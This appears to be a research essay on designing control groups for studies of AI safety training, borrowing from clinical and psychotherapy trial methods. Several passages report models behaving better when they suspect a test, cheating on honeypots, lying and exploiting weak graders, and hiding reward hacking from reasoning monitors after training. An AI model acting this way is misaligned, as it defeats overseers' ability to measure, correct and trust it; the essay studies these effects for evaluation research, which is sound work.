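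A model's awareness of being tested doesn't distort a comparison if its behaviour doesn't depend on that awareness. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in its constitution for Claude. The 43% figure suggests that Mythos 5.2 falls short, because by definition it includes only awareness that shaped a choice. But it doesn't show the size or direction of the effect. A model that suspects a test might refuse something it would otherwise have done, or the reverse. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing on this, which seems fair, since readers need to know the effect on behaviour to interpret the safety scores.

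If a model is aware in a share a of test conversations, its score is

Y = a·Y_aware + (1 − a)·Y_unaware

Suppose that the untrained and trained models both respond harmfully to 25% of requests when they are unaware of being tested, and to none when they are aware. If the untrained model is aware in 20% of test conversations and the trained one in 84%, their scores are 20% and 4%, the same as in the hypothetical case. In ordinary use, where neither is aware of a test, both would still respond harmfully to 25% of requests. The training lowered the score by making the model better at spotting tests.

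Safety training could plausibly have this effect because its examples are often contrived in the same way as tests. The model gets practice with contrived situations and learns that good behaviour earns reward in them. Training could also teach the model what graders reward, so that its awareness of being tested affects its behaviour more, even if that awareness hasn't increased. The control model has had neither kind of practice.

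*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows how much two models can differ here. The experiment used a honeypot, a task that deliberately includes a tempting way to cheat. In one condition, the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
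|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheats less than Fable 5.1 in both columns, by 23 points without the line and 46 points with it. Making the test obvious would therefore double the apparent improvement. The result probably applies to Mythos 5.2 too, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). However, the result comes from one honeypot, and peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 may also differ in much more than safety training.

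On peralice's wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, a comparison using only honeypots would make Fable 5.2 look safer than it is.

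Awareness of being tested does not always improve scores. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use (production). The tests concern agents that meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable production situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. In a further experiment, telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective substantially improved its results, and telling it an incorrect one made them substantially worse.

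That may explain the effect of peralice's line, which reveals part of the objective by stating that the benchmark measures behaviour. It also suggests that awareness acts less like an on/off switch than like an instruction the model infers. The model can infer the wrong instruction. *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes a model that behaved less safely because it concluded that the test measured its ability to deceive, and that it ought to pass.

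### Designs that reduce the effect of awareness

One approach is to make the test more realistic. Souly and colleagues began with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the user and makes up the output of the tested model's tools. Petri's scenes can be unconvincing, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake output, so the team inspected the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends to Anthropic's servers, and rebuilt Claude Code's tools and context management.

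To check the result, the researchers took tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code and ran them through the simulation. They showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to be from an evaluation. The best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. On the sabotage scenarios, however, the models could still tell the two apart, often citing how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was.

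Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness of being tested that comes from the environment, such as fake tool output, from awareness that comes from the task. Better simulation reduces the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable because nobody yet gives models many of the tasks in which sabotage would be most dangerous. The case study argues that suspicion caused by the task doesn't distort the results when the test has the same mix of tasks as real use, since the model would be just as suspicious there. That is right, but the argument doesn't cover tasks that models have yet to be given in real use.

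Petri's ability to rewind a conversation could also bias a comparison between a trained and an untrained model. The AI model running the test can go back to an earlier point and try again, and it often does so when the tested model refuses or voices suspicion, so a more suspicious model gets more attempts. Counting harm on any branch of the conversation then makes that model look worse, while counting awareness only on the last branch makes it look less suspicious than it was. The institute reports awareness on the last branch, on any branch and averaged over branches, and a study of training should do the same for each arm.

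Records of real use avoid the problem of realism altogether. Let G(w) be a model's harmful-response rate in use minus its rate in the test. Then

gain in use = gain on the test − [G(w₁) − G(w₀)]

In the example where awareness explained everything, G rises from 5 points for the untrained model to 21 for the trained one. Subtracting that 16-point rise from the 16-point gain on the test leaves no gain in use. A gap of any size doesn't distort the estimate if it is the same for both models. OpenAI has begun to track the gap directly, but to isolate the effect of safety training it would also need the gap for a matching model without that training.

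Usually no such record exists, because developers rarely release the version without safety training. Developers could instead give both models the start of a recorded real conversation and compare what each does next. This tests both models in real situations, but it measures only the next step, and the earlier turns contain another model's words, which may look odd.

Finally, researchers can measure awareness of being tested in every arm, including the one with a safety instruction, since an instruction not to cheat may suggest a test. Discarding the conversations in which a model was aware and comparing the rest can create a false gain. Suppose half the requests are contrived and half are natural, and the untrained model responds harmfully to 30% of the contrived ones and 10% of the natural ones. With no conversations discarded, its average is 20%. If the trained model recognises every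 contrived request as a test and behaves the same as before on the natural ones, its remaining conversations show a rate of 10%. Safety training then appears to have halved the rate of harmful responses, although both models respond harmfully to 10% of the natural requests.

Comparing the models on the same requests avoids that error. An even better comparison gives both models each test with and without a cue that it is a test, as peralice did. If the gain from training is much larger with the cue, awareness of being tested is probably contributing to it.

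None of this can show what a model would do if it were certain that nobody was watching. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. People checked the cases that their AI grader flagged, and all were false alarms. But they warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident of escaping detection. Such a model could behave well in a test it recognises, so finding no sabotage in either arm of a comparison doesn't rule this out.

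### Training that hides the behaviour

Testers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. This works only if the model writes down what it is doing. Training can make a model stop writing this down, and Google has published an example from its own work.

The behaviour in question was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as writing a program that passes the checks without solving the problem. By accident, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

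- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training.
- Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model's reasoning would have suggested a large improvement, while its solutions were getting worse. In Google's comparison run, where the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, which can increase during reinforcement learning for other reasons. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

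The 61% figure is based on a count of words, and the number of openly discussed shortcuts probably fell by much less. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a period at the start and 126 in an equal period at the end, matching the 26% rise. It would have discussed about 89 of them openly at the start and 80 at the end, a fall of about 10%. The number it took silently would have risen from about 11 to 46.

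Training changed t, the share of bad behaviour that the grader catches. A grader that finds only openly discussed shortcuts would have t = 88.8% before this training and 63.6% after it, so using the same grader for both models does not solve the problem. The comparison needs a measure that played no part in the training, much like a held-out test. For shortcuts, evaluators can check the finished program, or give both models tasks with known flaws and count how often each exploits them, whatever its reasoning contains.

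Penalties on reasoning aren't the only threat to this kind of evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested unreleased models and found that many properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Models also differ in how far they can control their written reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because a test for it didn't exist yet.

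The same weakness affects measurements of evaluation awareness, which often rely on what a model writes. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. But when Souly and colleagues directly asked the models to tell tests from real use, Opus 4.5 did slightly better in some settings. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers had no access to its reasoning.

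## Which control groups does a study of safety training need?

Even with a good test, the measured effect of safety training depends on what the trained model is compared with. In the hypothetical case, training appears to add 16 points compared with the untrained model, and two points compared with the untrained model given an instruction. Medical researchers have faced the choice of comparison for decades, and most of what they have learned applies here.

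### Control groups in medicine

The usual guide is *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), an ICH guideline that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published. According to the guideline, a control group has one major purpose, which is to separate outcomes that the treatment caused from outcomes with other causes. For example, patients might get better because the disease ran its course, because they expected to, or because of another treatment.

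The guideline lists five types of control:

- Placebo: patients get a dummy treatment that looks like the real one but lacks the drug.
- No treatment: patients get nothing extra, and everybody knows who is in which group.
- Different dose: patients get more or less of the same drug.
- Active treatment: patients get another drug, usually one that already works.
- Historical or external control: the comparison is with patients outside the trial, often from years earlier.

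The first four are concurrent controls: both groups come from the same population and go through the same trial over the same period. Researchers usually assign patients to the groups at random, which prevents systematic differences between the groups, including ones nobody has thought of. They also try to blind the trial, so that neither patients nor investigators know who received which treatment. A doctor who knows may look harder for improvement in one group, and an analyst who knows may find reasons to exclude patients with unwelcome results.

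A control group can still receive care. In an add-on trial, everyone gets the standard treatment plus either the new drug or a placebo.

### What happened in psychotherapy

Psychotherapy researchers have compared similar treatments with many different controls, so their trials show how much the choice matters. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, pooled 333 randomised trials with 41,480 participants. Some trials used a waiting list, whose members get the therapy later. Others used usual care, whatever that was locally. The effect size was 0.95 against waiting lists and 0.63 against usual care. (An effect size of 1 means that the average symptom scores of the two groups differ by one standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.)

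The therapy looked about 50% more effective in the waiting-list trials than in the usual-care trials, apparently because the people it was compared with did worse. Patients on waiting lists improved by only 0.37 over the course of a trial, against 0.64 for patients in usual care. Cuijpers and colleagues found few signs that patients in therapy improved more in one kind of trial than in the other.

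Other analyses had consistent results. *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression* pooled results for seven kinds of therapy. *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?* (Nikolakopoulou, Chaimani and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed 123 trials and reported odds ratios, which compare the odds that a patient's symptoms fall by at least half.

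| Analysis | Against a weaker control | Against a stronger control |
|---|---|---|
| Cuijpers and colleagues | 0.95 (waiting list) | 0.63 (usual care) |
| *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression* | 0.62 to 0.92 (waiting list) | 0.29 to 0.59 (usual care, six of the seven therapies) |
| Nikolakopoulou and colleagues, cognitive behavioural therapy | Odds ratio 4.59 (waiting list) | Odds ratio 1.70 (placebo pill) |

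To illustrate the last row, suppose that 20% of a control group improves that much. With an odds ratio of 4.59, about 53% of the therapy group would do so, compared with about 30% if the odds ratio were 1.70.

Being put on a waiting list can be worse than getting no treatment. Nikolakopoulou and colleagues estimate that people on a waiting list had about half the odds of improving that untreated people had. People who expect to start therapy soon may put off changing anything until it begins.

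*When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* (Locher, Gaab and Blease, 2018) explains why it is so hard to design a placebo for talk therapy. A sugar pill can match a real pill in everything but the drug. A sham therapy would have to leave out the technique under test but keep the sympathetic listener, the plausible explanation and the hope of recovery, which many researchers think account for much of therapy's benefit. Blinding also seems impossible, since therapists know which therapy they are giving. Researchers' loyalty to a therapy can also affect results, and the paper cites a meta-analysis in which controlling for this allegiance eliminated the difference between therapies and "placebos".

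### The same controls for a language model

Each of these designs has a fairly natural counterpart in a study of safety training.

| Design in medicine | Arms to compare with the trained model | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | The untrained model, with no instruction in either arm | The total effect of the training run, whatever its cause |
| Placebo | The same starting model after sham training | The effect of the safety content |
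| Different dose | The same starting model after more or less safety training | Whether the amount matters |
| Active treatment | The untrained model with the best available prompt | Whether training beats prompting (replacement value) |
| Add-on trial | The untrained model, with the same prompt in both arms | What training adds to the prompt (added value) |
| Historical control | The score in last year's model card | Possibly that the product improved |

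The untrained model without an instruction plays much the same role as a waiting list in a depression trial. The 16 points in the hypothetical case are a real effect, but hardly any developer who lacked the safety training would release the model with no safety instruction, just as few depressed people would choose to wait for treatment. A study can also accidentally make this control worse than no treatment, as a waiting list can be. Peng and colleagues found that removing a chat model's default system prompt weakened its safety, so removing the prompt from only the untrained model puts that model at a similar disadvantage.

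The FDA guideline for active controls includes a check on whether the older drug was given at a fair dose. If a new drug beats too small a dose of an old one, the trial still shows that the new drug works (unless the old one does harm), but it doesn't show that the new drug is better. A weak baseline prompt is equivalent to too small a dose. The people who write the baseline prompt are often the people who spent months on the training, so allegiance is a problem here too. One remedy is to have someone with no stake in the result write the prompt, with a fixed amount of time and a set of practice requests.

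The guideline also says that, with some exceptions, an add-on trial is likely to succeed only when the two treatments work through different mechanisms. Context distillation trains a model to behave as a prompt already made it behave, so if both arms include that prompt, the training may add nothing, even though it works well by itself.

A historical control is the weakest of these designs. According to an FDA guideline, such trials tend to overestimate how well treatments work and should be used only when the effect is dramatic and the disease very predictable. Comparing scores across model cards has the same weakness, because developers change the tests between cards, as xAI did when it changed how it grades the MASK honesty test. Clinical researchers can't bring past patients back for a new trial, but a developer that kept an old model's weights can run that model on the current test,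 with the current grader, in an afternoon. The developer therefore rarely has a good reason to reuse the old score.

### Where the analogy fails

Medical trials need random assignment to make their two groups alike. Two models can answer exactly the same requests, so neither gets harder ones than the other. Patients can also improve without treatment. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* cites an estimate that spontaneous change accounts for 25% to 45% of the treatment effect in three-arm trials, depending on the condition. A model's saved weights don't change by themselves, so comparing a model before and after training gives far stronger evidence than comparing a patient before and after a drug.

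Regression to the mean, a known problem in medical trials, can also mislead a study of safety training. Patients tend to join trials when their symptoms are at their worst, so many improve whether or not the treatment works. Similarly, suppose a model has a 20% chance of responding harmfully to each of 1,000 requests, and a researcher builds a test from the 200 or so requests on which it failed. The model's recorded rate of harmful responses on that test is 100%, because the researcher selected only failures. If the same model answered those requests again, about 20% of its responses would be harmful, so a trained model that had learned nothing would appear to have improved by 80 percentage points. The researcher must therefore run the test again on the untrained model as well as on the trained one. Even then, a test built from one model's failures is unfair if the two models have different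 weaknesses.

The more serious difference from a medical trial is that the treatment goes to the starting model instead of a patient, so one training run corresponds to one treated patient. A study that trains a model once and tests it on 10,000 requests is like a trial that takes 10,000 blood samples from a single patient. Researchers learn a great deal about that trained model but not much about the training method. A single run is enough to support a claim about one particular model, which is what a buyer needs, but researchers need several runs in each arm to support a claim about a training method. Randomisation also belongs at the level of the run, where random numbers should decide the order of the data and, when a study draws treatment and sham examples from one pool, which examples go to each arm.

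Blinding also works differently when the subjects are models. A model has no expectations about its treatment, but it may recognise that it is being tested, which can distort the results in a similar way. Graders, whether people or programs, and analysts still need to be blinded. Researchers can do this easily by removing the labels and system prompts from the responses and shuffling all arms together before grading. The blinding can still fail because safety-trained models often refuse in a recognisable style, much as patients can infer from side effects that they received the real drug. Analysts should decide how to treat unfinished or unreadable responses before they learn which arm is which.

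Many medical controls are unethical because doctors would have to withhold a drug that saves lives, but sham training harms nobody. It does take computing time, so when the real training run was enormous, it is reasonable to run the sham version on a smaller model or for a shorter time. Computing time is a poor reason to leave it out of a study of models with 8 billion weights.

### Why a study needs sham training

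A training run changes a model in ways that have nothing to do with the lesson. The model sees a particular format and style, possibly from another model's responses, and its weights move away from where earlier safety training left them. To separate these side effects from the effect of the safety content, let w_s be the weights after sham training:

Y(w₀, p, d) − Y(w₁, p, d) = [Y(w₀, p, d) − Y(w_s, p, d)] + [Y(w_s, p, d) − Y(w₁, p, d)]

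The first bracket is the effect that any similar training would have had, and the second is the effect of the safety content. In the hypothetical case, the total is a 16-point reduction. If sham training lowers harmful responses from 20% to 12%, the safety content accounts for only 8 of those points. If sham training raises them to 28%, the safety content accounts for a 24-point reduction, and the simple comparison understates its effect.

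Training without safety content can make a model more or less harmful, so a study shouldn't assume that it has no effect on safety. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained chat models on popular collections of ordinary, harmless instructions. Training on one of these collections raised the harmful-response rate of a small Llama 2 chat model from 0.3% to 16.1%. The Llama model with extra training in school mathematics became less harmful on one test and more harmful on another.

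Training with safety content can also increase harmful responses. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared several published methods on the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. One method, SafeChain, trains a model on 40,000 examples of safe reasoning and responses from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. After SafeChain training, the harmful-response rate rose from 4.5% to 39.0% on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, but fell slightly on another set, WildJailbreak, from 38.4% to 36.4%.

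The most likely explanation is that learning to write like DeepSeek-R1 weakened refusals that Qwen had already learned, but the comparison can't confirm this. A sham arm that trains Qwen only on DeepSeek-R1's responses to harmless requests could confirm it. If harmful responses also rise to about 39% in that arm, imitation caused the increase. If they stay near 4.5%, something is wrong with the safety examples.

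A sham can have effects of its own. The FDA guideline gives the example of skin cream trials, which often use the cream without the drug as the placebo, though the cream may itself help or harm. If it helps, the trial can still measure what the drug adds, but if it may harm, the guideline recommends a third group with no treatment, to show the total effect of drug and cream together. Similarly, a safety training method compared only with a harmful sham could look impressive when it had only repaired the damage from its own training run. Studies therefore need to include the model as it was before safety training, as well as the sham.

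### How to build a good sham

*Psychotherapy and Placebos* describes a placebo as a control that mimics the appearance of the real treatment except for the factor that researchers think does the healing. For training, that means keeping these things the same in both arms:

- the number of examples and their total length
- the format, including the chat template and any written reasoning
- the source of the responses, so that one arm doesn't learn from a better model
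- the settings of the training run, and the effort spent on tuning them
- the rule for choosing which version of the model to test

Some of the best control data comes from research on training that makes models behave worse. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without telling the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by praising tyranny or giving dangerous advice. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned.

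Without controls, the broad misalignment would have at least three possible explanations: fine-tuning on any 6,000 coding examples might cause it, insecure code might cause it, or the model might have learned something from the deception of giving users insecure code they hadn't asked for. The researchers built two control sets to tell these apart. One contained similar coding tasks with secure code. Models trained on it stayed well behaved, which rules out fine-tuning on code in general as the cause. The other kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Models trained on this "educational" set didn't become broadly misaligned either, so the insecure code alone can't be the cause, and the misalignment depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

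The educational set is a good control because it differs so little from the set it is compared with. A study of refusal training could also use a control that differs only slightly from the real training. Suppose the real training pairs harmful requests with polite refusals. A simple sham would pair harmless requests with helpful answers of the same length. This matches the amount of training, but it also teaches the model to comply with everything, which might make it more harmful than it was at the start. The sham would then inflate the apparent effect of safety training, as waiting lists do for therapy.

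A closer sham would train the model to refuse requests that it can't fulfil, such as opening a file that isn't there, rather than requests that are harmful. If this reduced harmful responses as much as the safety training did, the safety training would have taught the model to refuse more readily but not much about harm. A study with the budget should run both shams, because they address different objections.

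### ThinkSafe and the amount of training

Lee and colleagues included something close to a sham control when they tested their method, ThinkSafe. The method puts an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. A separate program discards any unsafe responses, and the model then trains on the rest without the instruction. It also trains on its own ordinary responses to harmless requests.

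In the sham-like arm, the model trains on its own responses to the same pool of requests but is never given the refusal instruction. This arm isn't a pure sham, because the program keeps a request only if all five sampled responses are safe. The model therefore mostly trains on requests it already answered safely.

| Qwen3-8B | Safety average (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.6 |
| Own responses, no refusal instruction | 21.3 |
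| SafePath, as published | 20.7 |
| SafePath, on ThinkSafe's requests | 11.5 |
| ThinkSafe | 4.5 |

(The safety average is the mean of three harmful-response rates and one over-refusal rate, so it mixes two things that are better kept apart. Here the over-refusal rate is between 0.4% and 2% in every row for which the paper gives it, so nearly all of the movement comes from harmful responses.)

Self-training without the instruction brought no improvement, which is good evidence that ThinkSafe's gain comes from the responses that the instruction produced. The two SafePath rows show why a study should also match the amount of training. SafePath teaches a model to begin its reasoning with a reminder to think about safety. Its original version uses 400 examples, while ThinkSafe draws on a collection of 40,000. In the published versions, ThinkSafe leads by about 16 points. When Lee and colleagues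 trained SafePath on the same requests as ThinkSafe, ThinkSafe's lead shrank to 7 points. More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from the choice and number of requests.

ThinkSafe still does better in the fairer comparison, by a good margin. But the results don't include the untrained model with a safety instruction at test time, which is the obvious active control for a method that gets its training data from an instruction. This control might do well, since the program classified only 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's prompted responses to harmful requests as unsafe during data generation. However, that instruction told the model which requests were harmful, whereas with a real system prompt the model would have to judge that itself.

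The low over-refusal rates may not hold on other tests, either. Ri and colleagues tested ThinkSafe on the same model with different harmless requests and measured 44.6% over-refusal, compared with 1.2% here.

### Could the study have found a difference?

Suppose a trained model and a prompted model both give harmful responses to 5% of requests. Maybe both methods work, or maybe the test is so easy that any model would score 5%. The FDA guideline uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or useless one. A trial that finds a difference has shown that it had this ability. One that finds no difference has not. (How close two results must be to count as equal is a separate matter, which depends on the margin and the sample size.)

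The guideline's solution is a three-arm trial that compares the new drug with a placebo and a drug known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect an effect of that size. In a study of safety training, the untrained model without an instruction provides the same check. The two results of 5% are informative if that model scores 20%, but show very little if it also scores 5%.

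A test often fails to distinguish between training methods because the untrained model already does well on it. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with ThinkSafe and, separately, with DirectRefusal, which teaches immediate refusals without real reasoning. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, the untrained model scored 3.2% (lower is safer), ThinkSafe 0% and DirectRefusal 0.6%. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the scores were 29.9%, 6.3% and 21.6%. A study that used only StrongReject might have concluded that the two methods were about equally good.

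A study claiming that something is absent needs a different control, one where it is known to be present. Under the guideline, a trial meant to show that a drug doesn't cause a side effect should ordinarily include another drug that does. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by the models they tested. Running a model deliberately trained to sabotage research through the same scenarios would show whether their test could detect sabotage.

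### Controls in a test of alignment midtraining

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these controls. Before a language model learns to chat, it learns to predict a huge amount of ordinary text, a stage called pretraining. Alignment midtraining continues that stage with documents about how an AI should behave. Researchers hope the model will learn principles from these documents and apply them in situations that its later training never covers.

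The study takes place in an invented world called Dispatch, where the model assigns trading crews to jobs. It can choose crews by a written charter, which sets out who qualifies and whose turn it is, or it can choose whichever crew costs least. The charter never mentions cost. Because the rules are invented, a model can't have learned them from its earlier training. The researchers gave each starting model one of three kinds of midtraining:

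- Charter: documents about dispatchers who follow the charter.
- Coin: documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.
- Control: the same number of tokens of unrelated, ordinary documents.

All arms then went through the same basic chat training, followed by fine-tuning on examples of the task.

In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven rules. Afterwards, the Charter and Control models both followed those five rules about as well as the test could measure. A study without the control would have credited midtraining with a success that fine-tuning achieved by itself. The two rules that appeared only in the midtraining documents were a better test:

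| Model | Control | Charter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% | 34 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% | 11 points |

The Control models had never read these two rules, but their choices still agreed with them about a fifth to a quarter of the time, perhaps by luck or because another rule led to the same crew. So the effect of midtraining on GLM-4.5-Air is 34 points, not 53. This is a real improvement, but the model still breaks an important rule nearly half the time, so nobody could rely on it.

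This control matches the amount of text but not its kind. Half of the Charter arm's text came from synthetic documents about the world of Dispatch, while the Control arm's text was all ordinary. Part of the 34 points could therefore come from familiarity with the setting and its vocabulary. A closer control would use Dispatch documents that leave out the two rules.

Another experiment includes that closer control, because its Charter and Coin models were trained on equal amounts of text about the same world. The researchers then fine-tuned both on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew, and tested them on cases where the two conflicted. The Charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the Coin model chose profit 92% of the time. Since the amount of training and the setting were the same for both, the gap must come from the motive described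 in the documents.

The effect of midtraining was also easy to undo. When the researchers replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples, 164 in all, with cases in which the assistant chose profit over the charter, the Charter model's rule-following fell from 90% to 13%. Replacing 2% with charter-following examples cut the Coin model's profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. The paper gives the size of the conflicting data as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, but either figure is tiny next to the 190 million tokens of midtraining. Real training data surely contains some examples that contradict the developer's principles, so this result is worrying for anyone who relies on midtraining alone.

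The model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time both described it correctly and endorsed it at about the same rate. Asking models about their principles had no assay sensitivity for their behavior, so a chat test would have missed the change.

Baines and colleagues also varied the amount of midtraining, from 1 million to 1 billion tokens across their models. Changing the mix of fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than even large changes in the amount of midtraining. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, didn't respond to midtraining at any of the three amounts they tried, up to 50 million tokens.

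In one further experiment, the Charter arm had 190 million tokens of midtraining and the control had 50 million. The researchers replaced the supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a different model, and the Charter arm's lead over the control fell from 34 points to 8 when the model answered without reasoning. The mismatch in midtraining was the same under both methods, so it probably doesn't explain the fall, but it makes the 8-point lead hard to interpret.

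Most of the study's cells contain only one training run. A drop from 90% to 13% is far too large for the random seed to explain, especially since the pattern recurs across model sizes. But the seed alone can noticeably change the result of fine-tuning, so the 11-point gain for Gemma 3 27B could shrink a lot, or grow, in a second run.

The study used public methods, and its researchers expect that leading developers have better ones. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution did improve behaviour in very different situations, and Baines and colleagues note that such effects can persist through later reinforcement learning. The two results may be compatible, since Anthropic's later training presumably encouraged the same behaviour as its documents. Researchers could test this by running Anthropic's method with a small share of conflicting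 examples, alongside a control with the same amount of unrelated text.

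## Which part of a training method does the work?

In a typical training method, a developer collects requests, has a model write responses, filters or rewrites them, and trains on the result. A comparison with sham training can show that the safety content as a whole matters, but a developer planning the next run also wants to know which steps to keep. Similarly, a course of psychotherapy combines several techniques, and researchers have run experiments for over half a century to find out which ones matter.

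Psychotherapy researchers use two designs to test whether one part of a treatment contributes to its effect. A dismantling study takes a part out of a treatment and compares the reduced version with the full one. An additive study puts a new part into a treatment and compares the result with the original. In both designs, as Ahn and Wampold (2001) explain in *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?*, the two groups get the same treatment except for one part, so a difference in outcome is evidence that the part contributes. The reduced version is also a more convincing control than a sham therapy, because it is a real treatment that therapists can give with confidence.

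### Two therapies taken apart

Cognitive therapy for depression has three main parts. Behavioural activation gets patients to be more active. The second part teaches them to change the negative thoughts that come automatically when something upsetting happens. The third works on core schemas, the underlying beliefs that are supposed to produce those thoughts. According to the theory behind the therapy, it works by changing core schemas.

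Jacobson and Dobson tested this theory in *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression* (1996). They randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to behavioural activation alone, activation plus work on automatic thoughts, or the full therapy. All three groups did about equally well, both at the end of treatment and later. *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?* (Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, 2013) says the trial helped revive interest in behavioural treatments, because people took it to show that activation works as well as the whole package. A later trial suggested that activation works better than cognitive therapy in severe depression, but Lorenzo-Luaces and Dobson (2019), in *Is Behavioral Activation (BA) More Effective than Cognitive Therapy (CT)*, point out that nobody had replicated its findings.

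Marsha Linehan and colleagues tested the components of dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a treatment for borderline personality disorder that includes weekly individual therapy and a group that teaches skills such as tolerating distress. *The use of CAMS and DBT to effectively treat patients* describes the trial, which had 99 participants, all women at high risk of suicide. One arm received the full treatment. The second kept the skills group but replaced DBT's individual therapy with a different kind. The third kept DBT's individual therapy but replaced the skills group with an activity-based support group. Every arm therefore had both a group and an individual therapist.

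Suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts and use of crisis services improved by similar amounts in all three arms, but self-injury without suicidal intent fell further in the two arms with DBT skills training. A study that averaged all the outcomes might have missed this effect of the skills training. Similarly, a study of safety training that averaged results across settings could miss the effect of a part that reduces harmful responses in chat but has no effect when the model uses tools.

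The trial was meant to give every arm the same amount of therapy, but *What Works in the Treatment of Borderline Personality Disorder* (Choi-Kain, Finch and colleagues, 2017) reports an average of 55.3 hours in the full package and 31.7 hours in the arm with DBT skills training only. The full package still did not do significantly better than that arm. The extra hours can't explain this, because if anything they should have helped the full package.

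### Why "no difference" may mean too few patients

A trial that finds no significant difference may just be too small. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To compare two groups on those terms, they need about

n = 15.7 / d²

patients in each group, where d is the effect size. The depression trial had 50 patients per group, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.56 or more. Bell and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.48 for a whole active treatment compared with a placebo. The trial could therefore have missed a part that was worth as much as an entire average therapy.

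Most component studies (the general name for the two designs) are smaller still. Those that Bell and colleagues collected averaged 23 patients per group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.84. If one part of a therapy has an effect of 0.24, half that of an average therapy, a study needs about 270 patients per group to detect it. A study with 23 per group has about a one in eight chance of detecting it, so most such studies would report "no significant difference" for a part that works.

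Pooling the studies helps:

| Analysis | Studies or comparisons | Advantage of the treatment with more parts |
|---|---|---|
| Ahn and Wampold, both designs | 27 | −0.20 (−0.54 to 0.15) |
| Bell and colleagues, dismantling | 30 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |
| Bell and colleagues, additive, end of treatment | 34 | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.24) |
| Bell and colleagues, additive, follow-up | 32 | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.41) |

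(The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The figures from Bell and colleagues are for the problem that the therapy was meant to treat.)

Ahn and Wampold concluded that the specific ingredients of therapy do not cause its benefits, and that an occasional study finding otherwise must be a false positive. I think their evidence is too weak for that conclusion. Their own interval includes an average benefit of up to 0.15, which is about the benefit later found for added parts. Bell and colleagues reanalysed the same group of studies and got an average closer to zero, −0.08. In adult depression alone, 16 component studies give an average advantage of 0.21 for the fuller treatment. Only one of those studies was large enough to detect a small effect.

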